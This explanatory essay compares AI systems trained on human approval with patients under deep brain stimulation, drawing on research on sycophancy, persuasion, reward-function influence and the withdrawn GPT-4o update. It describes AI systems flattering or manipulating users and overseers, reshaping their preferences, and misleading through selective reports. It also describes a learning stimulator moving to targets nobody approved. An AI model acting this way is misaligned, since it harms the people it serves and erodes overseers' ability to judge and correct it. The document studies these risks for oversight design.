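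What a system learns also depends on its horizon, the number of steps over which it is trained to maximise reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that a system with a five-step horizon cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to pay off. But short horizons aren't safe either, because a system with a one-step horizon will choose clickbait, which wins a click at once and loses the reader's trust only later.

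### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

People disagree about when influence becomes manipulation. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues separate four things that a definition might include.

| Term | Meaning | Example with Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training | Praise raises his scores |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it reasons or plans about how the behaviour affects some objective | When praise stops working, it switches to another tactic that raises his scores |
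| Covertness | The degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences | He thinks the reports have simply improved |
| Harm | On one proposal, the person would have been better off on balance without the action | He approves plans that leave failing pipes in the ground |

A system with an incentive to flatter may not do so, because it may have too little data or training to learn that flattery is rewarded. "Intent" here distinguishes a reliable pattern of flattery from a compliment that happens to work by chance. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or to blame, and designers remain responsible for what they build.

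Covertness matters because people cannot consent to influence they do not notice, and may fail to resist it. It is hard to measure because asking Omar whether the system has been trying to change his mind may prompt him to say yes. Harm is even harder to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the influence. Comparing Omar now with how he was last year is not enough, since people also change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them.

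### When behaviour stops showing what a person wants

A system meant to serve Omar has to work out what he wants, but it cannot do so from his behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It treats a person's behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

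Many combinations of preferences and judgment produce the same behaviour. If Omar approves every plan, he may want sound repairs and judge plans well, or he may want bad repairs and judge plans so poorly that he keeps choosing good ones. The second explanation is absurd, but no amount of watching him will rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd ones can be just as simple. An observer has to add assumptions about when people reason badly.

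In an appendix, they use this framework to define overriding someone's preferences. The system can leave the person alone or change their behaviour so that they act as if they had a different reward function, which the system chooses. Their mild example is manipulative advertising, and their extreme ones are drug injections and coercive brain surgery. Afterwards, an observer could say either that the person is still rational and wants something new, or that the person wants the same things as before and the system has taken over their behaviour.

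Armstrong and Mindermann express the second reading in terms of regret. Regret is *V* − *W*, where *V* is the most the person could expect to achieve, as measured by their real reward function, and *W* is what they achieve by that same measure after the change. An action overrides the person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour produces high regret.

A system can gain by doing this even if it is trying to serve the person and thinks the new wants are probably not real. Suppose it assigns probability *e* to the new reward function being correct, and the person's new behaviour achieves *N* by that function. Overriding the person then has an expected value of *eN* + (1 − *e*)*W*, compared with *V* for leaving them alone.

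Suppose Omar's real aim is a network without leaks, which is difficult to achieve, so *V* is 60. A changed Omar who wants only cheerful reports is very easy to satisfy, so *N* is 1,000. His new behaviour still achieves 40 by his real aim, a regret of 20. If the system thinks there is a 5% chance (*e*) that he really wants cheerful reports, overriding him is worth 50 + 38 = 88, which is more than *V*. This holds whenever *e* is above about 2%. The system can choose which desires to instil, so it will look for ones that are easy to satisfy.

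Oddly, the definition also counts a system as overriding Omar when it merely fails to make him perfectly rational, and a system could gain by taking control of an irrational person to improve them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The framework also measures regret by one fixed reward function, so if Omar learned something and changed his aims for good reasons, his new behaviour could look like an override.

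### A reward function that the system can change

The 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues removes that fixed point. At each step, the system's action can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so an action can be good by one and bad by another. If no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the model alone does not determine what the system should do.

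In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate seeing them at minus 100, but once he believes them, he rates seeing more at plus 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead, because his later approval outweighs his early objection.

We can describe Omar's case with similar numbers. The system can send a plain report, which scores 5 by his standard and leaves that standard unchanged. Or it can run a flattering campaign that praises his judgment and presents the system's errors as bold experiments. The campaign scores 2 by his original standard, but it changes what he looks for, and it scores 9 by his new standard. Assume that he would get the plain report if the system didn't try to influence him.

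| Rule for choosing | Plain report | Flattering campaign | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use his earlier standard | 5 | 2 | Plain report |
| Use the standard he ends up with | 5 | 9 | Campaign |
| Average the earlier and later standards | 5 | 5.5 | Campaign |
| Use his standard at the time, looking one week ahead | 5 | 2 | Plain report |
| Add up his scores as he gives them over four weeks | 20 | 29 | Campaign |
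| Use the standard he would have had without the system's influence | 5 | 2 | Plain report |
| Forbid any change to his standard | 5 | Not allowed | Plain report |
| Require an option to be at least as good as the plain report by every standard he could come to have | Passes | Fails, because 2 is less than 5 | Plain report |

The campaign scores 2 in the first week and 9 in each of the next three, for a four-week total of 29. Flattery is already ahead after two weeks, by 11 to 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. A system that adds up ratings will cause the change if the change would raise the person's long-run average rating and the system looks far enough ahead.

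With a weighted average, Omar's system sends the plain report only if his earlier standard gets more than four-sevenths of the weight (about 57%). A more effective campaign would raise that threshold, so no fixed mixture is safe against a system that can make its overseer pleased enough.

Five of the eight rules reject the campaign, which seems like a good reason to adopt one of them. The same numbers can also describe a system that teaches Omar instead of flattering him. In this version, Omar has always preferred reports that sound certain, but the system starts giving the probability that each pipe will fail and shows him past cases in which a confident forecast was wrong. He finds the first report tedious and rates it 2. Once he understands probabilities, he rates the same kind of report 9.

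Each rule either allows both the lesson and the flattery or rejects both, with one possible exception. The rule based on the standard he would have had without the system's influence would allow the lesson if he was going to learn about probabilities anyway. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

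Each of the cautious rules has further problems. Using the earlier standard preserves whatever the person thought when that standard was recorded. If Omar had already come to expect flattery by then, the system would keep him that way. Using the earlier standard can even lead the system to influence the person more. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him dislike the life. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

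A system that looks only one step ahead can favour clickbait and is less capable. Forbidding a system to change what people want, or requiring every possible standard to agree, often leaves doing nothing as the only option. Carroll and colleagues also consider naming one standard as correct, but somebody then has to decide which. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable.

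The scores don't account for how the change happened. Omar could ask for the lesson, check the past cases and explain why he now prefers probabilities, but he could hardly defend a preference for praise in the same way. A rule that took account of consent and reasons might distinguish the two stories. Carroll and colleagues suggest using reward functions that evaluate changes from one reward function to another. This would at least let Omar say in advance that he welcomes lessons and objects to flattery.

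### Flattery and users' judgment

Much of the evidence on whether AI systems influence people in this way comes from ordinary users. Researchers call a system sycophantic if it agrees with people or flatters them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates may differ.

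Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were afterward about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version. One possible reason, given in the study's 2025 preprint, is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

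In a separate experiment with written replies, participants' beliefs about whether the advice came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference. The effects were stronger in people who saw the adviser as objective. That is worrying for oversight, because someone who thinks a system is impartial may be easier for it to influence.

The participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar preference in everyday tasks. Users were less satisfied with a deliberately objective AI than with a strongly sycophantic one, and rated it lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47). The unmodified version's scores did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore have little reason to make the system more objective.

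Approval may also be a poor guide to lasting benefit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time but did not increase their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives.

OpenAI has described how users' approval fed back into training. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward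 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This shows that training on approval can produce flattery that nobody intended. It does not show that the model changed its users' standards and was then rewarded for doing so, because users may have liked flattery from the start.

### Users who hand over their decisions

Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

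In many of the worrying cases, users asked for the influence. Some had the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner, complete with emojis and instructions on when to send it, and appeared to send the text unchanged. A few regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me", much as one of the Brisbane patients said of his behaviour under stimulation. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

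Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Low ratings can therefore help identify harms that users notice, but users may rate a harmful conversation highly if they don't notice the harm.

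Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, which stands in for human approval during training, would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Users seemed to like disempowering answers, but giving the preference model more answers to choose from did not make it select them much more or less often.

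These findings are limited because the classifiers made mistakes and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow what most users did next. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them. Users who rated a conversation highly may have had good reasons to want someone else to decide.

### Open and covert persuasion

AI systems can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In conversations about British policy, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by about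 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, more than three times as much as canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that also found factual detail mattered more than personalisation or model size, though studies of personalisation have had conflicting results.

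Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. But among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Those participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views by working arguments into other conversations. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for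 the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The larger figure comes from questions asked immediately after the open conversation, so the effect would probably shrink over time, as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

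The chatbot's covert arguments failed to persuade people partly because they were rare. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. But rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

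Users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust in it did not fall measurably.

A smaller experiment in the same project is more relevant to oversight. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted account had a clearer effect when people had a reason to discuss the topic, as overseers do every working day.

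### What is known about overseers

There is much less direct evidence about people who supervise AI for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on its auditors, but they did not test this. Their participants were members of the public who discussed government policy with an AI system, and none of them was checking its work.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is one of the few real cases that involve supervisors. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the company's usual evaluations and small user trials showed nothing alarming. Some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness and released the update because the other results were good. The supervisors mistakenly relied on measures that included users' approval. There is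 no sign that the model flattered the supervisors themselves into releasing it.

It is unclear whether overseers would be easier or harder to influence than users. A lack of openings limited covert persuasion in the field experiment, but that would not protect Omar, who has to read what the system writes about itself. He also depends on the system for much of his information. But he knows that judging it is his job, he may have training, and he can send someone to check whether a pipe is leaking, which a flattering report cannot change.

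Researchers could test this directly by recruiting professional reviewers of AI systems and having each score the same 20 old reports. For the next two months, half would receive plain reports from a system with known faults, and the other half would receive flattering reports about the same faults. Everyone would then score the 20 old reports again, mixed with unfamiliar ones to make them harder to remember.

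Counting the faults each group missed would show whether flattery had made the reviewers less careful. The contents of the old reports would be the same as before, so if the flattered group now marked down the blunt ones more than the other group did, the system would have changed the standard those reviewers used to judge it.

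## How far the comparison between patients and AI overseers holds

Helen's neurologist and Omar's company have the same problem. Each uses a person's approval to check something that helps to produce that approval.

The word "veto" can make this parallel hard to see. When Helen refuses a lower amplitude, she vetoes her neurologist's proposal but approves of the stimulation, which continues if her refusal is respected. Her refusal therefore corresponds to a high score from Omar. His veto of a repair plan corresponds to a patient asking for less current, as Nadia might if she felt too placid.

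### What approval is worth after influence

Suppose half of the repair plans that Omar sees are good. His approval is evidence that a plan is good only if he approves good plans more often than bad ones. These invented figures show how flattery might affect that evidence.

| | Good plans he approves | Bad plans he approves | Chance that an approved plan is good | Chance that a vetoed plan is bad |
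|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before flattery | 90% | 30% | 75% | 88% |
| After flattery | 98% | 90% | 52% | 83% |

After the flattery, the company learns almost nothing from Omar's approval, because a plan he approves is only slightly more likely to be good than the 50% chance it had before he looked at it. His vetoes are nearly as reliable as before but much rarer, and he now stops only 10% of bad plans, down from 70%. His vetoes stay reliable because the flattery pushes him only toward approval. If it made him so careless that he answered at random, his vetoes would be worthless too.

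A few writers discuss AI influence and brain interventions together. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding someone's preferences applies equally to influence through words and through surgery. *On artificial intelligence and manipulation* argues that manipulation by AI is the same in kind as manipulation by people, but may be more likely to get past a person's mental defences. It links this to "neurorights", proposed rights over one's own brain and mind. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that people may not notice influence through warmth, framing or gentle repetition, and concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy.

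None of these works compares a patient's refusal with a professional overseer's approval. That closer comparison rests on argument, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Where patients and overseers differ

A stimulator with fixed settings pursues no goal. It may make Helen elated, but if her neurologist asks her daughter about her instead, it will not begin to influence the daughter. A system trained on approval can adapt to a new evaluator. If Omar's company adds his manager's scores to the training, the system may learn to please the manager as well. A medical check can therefore stay useful for years, while a check on an AI can stop working once its results are used in training, so the company needs some checks whose results are never used that way.

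Electrical current also changes Helen's judgment without giving her a reason. But Omar's system can show him good evidence that a pipe will fail, and he would then be right to change his mind. So a change in an overseer's views is a weaker warning sign than a patient's sudden change after an adjustment.

Even so, a system can mislead its overseer with true statements by reporting its successes and leaving out its failures. *Situating Vulnerability* describes another risk, that a person who relies on a system for a long time will stop forming their own reasons and consulting people who might disagree. An overseer in that position could give excellent reasons for a decision without having checked any of them.

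A clinician can switch off a stimulator and often see its effects fade within hours, although the factory supervisor's mania lasted for weeks. Omar's beliefs can't be switched off in this way, and although persuasion tends to fade over months, he gets a new report every week. The company could go back to an older version of the system, but this would not restore the standard Omar used before. Because the company cannot ask him again without the influence, it has to rely on other people or on records from before he began the job.

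The company's main advantage is that it can ask other people, while there is only one Helen. Suppose five overseers vote on each plan, and each wrongly approves 20% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly approves about 6%. But suppose they all read the same system's summaries, and for 10% of bad plans those summaries mislead all five. Each overseer could still have a 20% error rate, but the majority would now wrongly approve about 11%, even if their other mistakes were independent. Adding overseers would bring the first figure close to zero but could never bring the second below 10%.

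### Comparing exposed and unexposed judges

A clinician can question the same patient with the stimulator on and off. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare people who have used a system with similar people who have not used it or have used a neutral version.

In a 2026 experiment, Velez and colleagues compared a slanted chatbot with a balanced one and found an influence that would be hard to see in any one person. But the participants were not checking the chatbot's work, so the experiment does not show how much an overseer's standards would change.

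The effect was also small, at 0.168 standard deviations. With one measurement per person, researchers would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company with a dozen overseers would probably miss it, although it could improve its chances by having each overseer score many reports.

Even a clear difference would not show which group was right, because the exposed overseers might have learned something. Omar's company would have to compare both groups' scores with facts that the system cannot change, such as which pipes later burst.

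### Limits written in advance

A Ulysses contract records a patient's wishes before their judgment changes. People can give an AI system similar instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it might ignore the instruction and soothe her worries about her health.

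The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems even if users later approve of them. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Playing with the Brain*, explains that the ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that manipulate people without their awareness, impair their ability to make informed choices and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's explanatory text mentions machine-brain interfaces as one possible means of manipulation. The ban applies even when people consent, except to medical techniques used with explicit consent.

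The ban shows that lawmakers can write a limit that a manipulated person cannot waive. It does not show that any system has influenced its overseers, or that a regulator could detect such influence. It might not cover Omar's flattering reports, since he can see the praise and the harm might be too small. For implants, the medical exception brings back the original difficulty because, as Chaudhuri notes, it is doubtful whether consent is voluntary and informed when the technology is changing how the person thinks.

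Developers can also write more specific limits, such as a rule that reports must list every failed repair. Omar could check whether a report follows that rule even if he had come to enjoy the praise, because the answer does not depend on his opinion of the report.

### Outside evaluators

An independent psychiatrist has less reason than the treating team to defend a stimulator's settings. Outside researchers can play a similar role for AI. Cheng and colleagues did not build the models whose flattery they measured in 2026. They compared the models' verdicts with those of Reddit readers, so this measure did not depend on whether users liked the answers.

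Their study shows that outsiders can find flattery that satisfaction ratings would reward. It does not show whether the models had influenced their developers' staff, or whether a model would influence an evaluator who worked with it for months. An evaluator who relies on the system's summaries is not fully independent, even if another organisation pays their salary.

Evaluators also need some power. Victoria's tribunal can refuse to allow psychiatric surgery, but the experts who raised concerns about the GPT-4o update in 2025 could not stop its release.

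### When an AI model controls the implant

The two problems arise together when an AI model chooses the stimulation, but such devices are still mostly experimental. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* notes that some closed-loop stimulators only follow fixed rules, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is still largely limited to preclinical work or simulations in this field.

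Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, tested learned controllers in four patients during monthly clinic visits. Every two seconds, the controller chose an amplitude between zero and the level that clinicians had set for ordinary stimulation. It lost one point whenever beta activity, a brain rhythm linked to Parkinson's symptoms, exceeded a threshold, and up to 0.3 points for using current. Full amplitude was therefore worth using if it brought the rhythm below the threshold. The controllers used 20 to 55% less energy than ordinary stimulation, and most measures of symptoms did not differ significantly. Each session lasted only 5 to 20 minutes, too short to show much about longer-term changes in mood.

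Patients also rated each session from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues left these ratings out of the training reward because they came only once per session, but used them in a method for ranking controllers before the next visit. Approval can therefore shape a system that was not directly trained on it. Suppose two controllers steady a patient's hands equally well, but one also lifts the patient's mood and gets an 8 instead of a 7. Researchers would tend to choose that one and might develop it further.

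Other methods give approval a larger role. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes patients comparing groups of settings as if they were trying on glasses. That works well for tremor, but a setting that alters mood can change how the patient makes the comparison. Researchers could instead use a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as a test of cognitive control, the ability to adjust behaviour to suit a goal. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) studied in rats whether an algorithm could find settings that improve cognitive control. A patient could score well on such a test and still dislike what the stimulation was doing to them.

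*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) proposes that a controller for Parkinson's disease keep learning after implantation, so that a neurologist would no longer need to tune it. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, describe how such learning could go wrong in treating depression. In their hypothetical case, a patient agrees to stimulation of mood circuits that involve serotonin. After several months, the algorithm starts to stimulate reward circuits instead, which averts a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive. Tesink and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and then performs another procedure without asking. The patient and her doctor can both switch the device off, but they may not know that it has changed targets until she feels the effects.

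Tesink and colleagues also consider the view that such a device becomes part of the patient's own agency. On that view, nobody else has interfered with her mind, but her doctor would still have reason to ask whether she would want the stimulation if the device had not affected her.

The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) proposes that a learning stimulator stay within approved voltages, frequencies and pulse widths. Any departure would trigger a clinical review, and clinicians could restore an earlier version of the model. These limits might not have protected Tesink's patient, because a device with contacts in both circuits could switch between them without exceeding any limit. The limits should also specify which contacts the model may use.

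*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) describes simulations in which a standard search method often missed the best settings when the effects were small, mainly because it tried extreme settings too often. Clinicians should therefore test the extremes of the approved range as carefully as the settings they expect the model to use.

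### Which veto would still carry information

Suppose Nadia's clinic gives her a stimulator whose AI model learns from her evening mood ratings. She might object in several ways to what the clinic or the device does.

| What Nadia does | Could the stimulation have caused it? | What it tells her psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to return to an earlier version of the model | Yes, because the model learns to produce states that she rates highly | Little, unless she has other reasons |
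| Presses stop at her aunt's funeral because she wants to feel sad | Probably not, if the stimulation makes her less sad | The device is interfering with a feeling she values |
| Asks for less stimulation on several good days | Probably not, for the same reason | She may have a lasting objection |
| Says she dislikes a trial period before learning which stimulation she received | Possibly, but knowing the setting did not influence her | She dislikes its effects, especially if she gives the same answer when the period is repeated |

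The funeral example comes from Richter, who points out that a device can track brain activity without detecting that sadness suits the occasion. Richter would let a device choose among goals only if the patient can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. Nadia's stop button lets her interrupt the stimulation, but to challenge the model's changes, she also needs a record of them.

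Nadia's clinic could model the blind comparison on a planned trial. According to UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*, ten participants will each have 12 weeks of closed-loop stimulation, 12 of fixed intermittent stimulation and 12 of sham treatment, in varying order. Neither the patients nor the clinicians who rate them are meant to know which treatment is active. The clinic could ask Nadia at the end of each period whether she wanted to continue. If she said yes every time, even after the sham treatment, the clinic could learn little about the stimulation from her approval.

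Her vetoes are informative only while they go against the model's influence, so the clinic has to know the direction of that influence, which could change if the model keeps learning. If the model began to make her anxious, for example, the stimulation might be the reason she asked to stop. Her psychiatrist should still stop the stimulation, because she is distressed, but could not treat her request as proof that she wanted to give up the treatment.

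The clinic should also avoid training the model on her use of the stop button. If the model lost points for each press, it could learn to reduce presses either by stimulating her better or by making her less likely to press. Clinicians could instead review the presses and tighten the model's limits by hand. But if they then chose between versions of the model by counting presses, they would favour any version that made her less willing to object.
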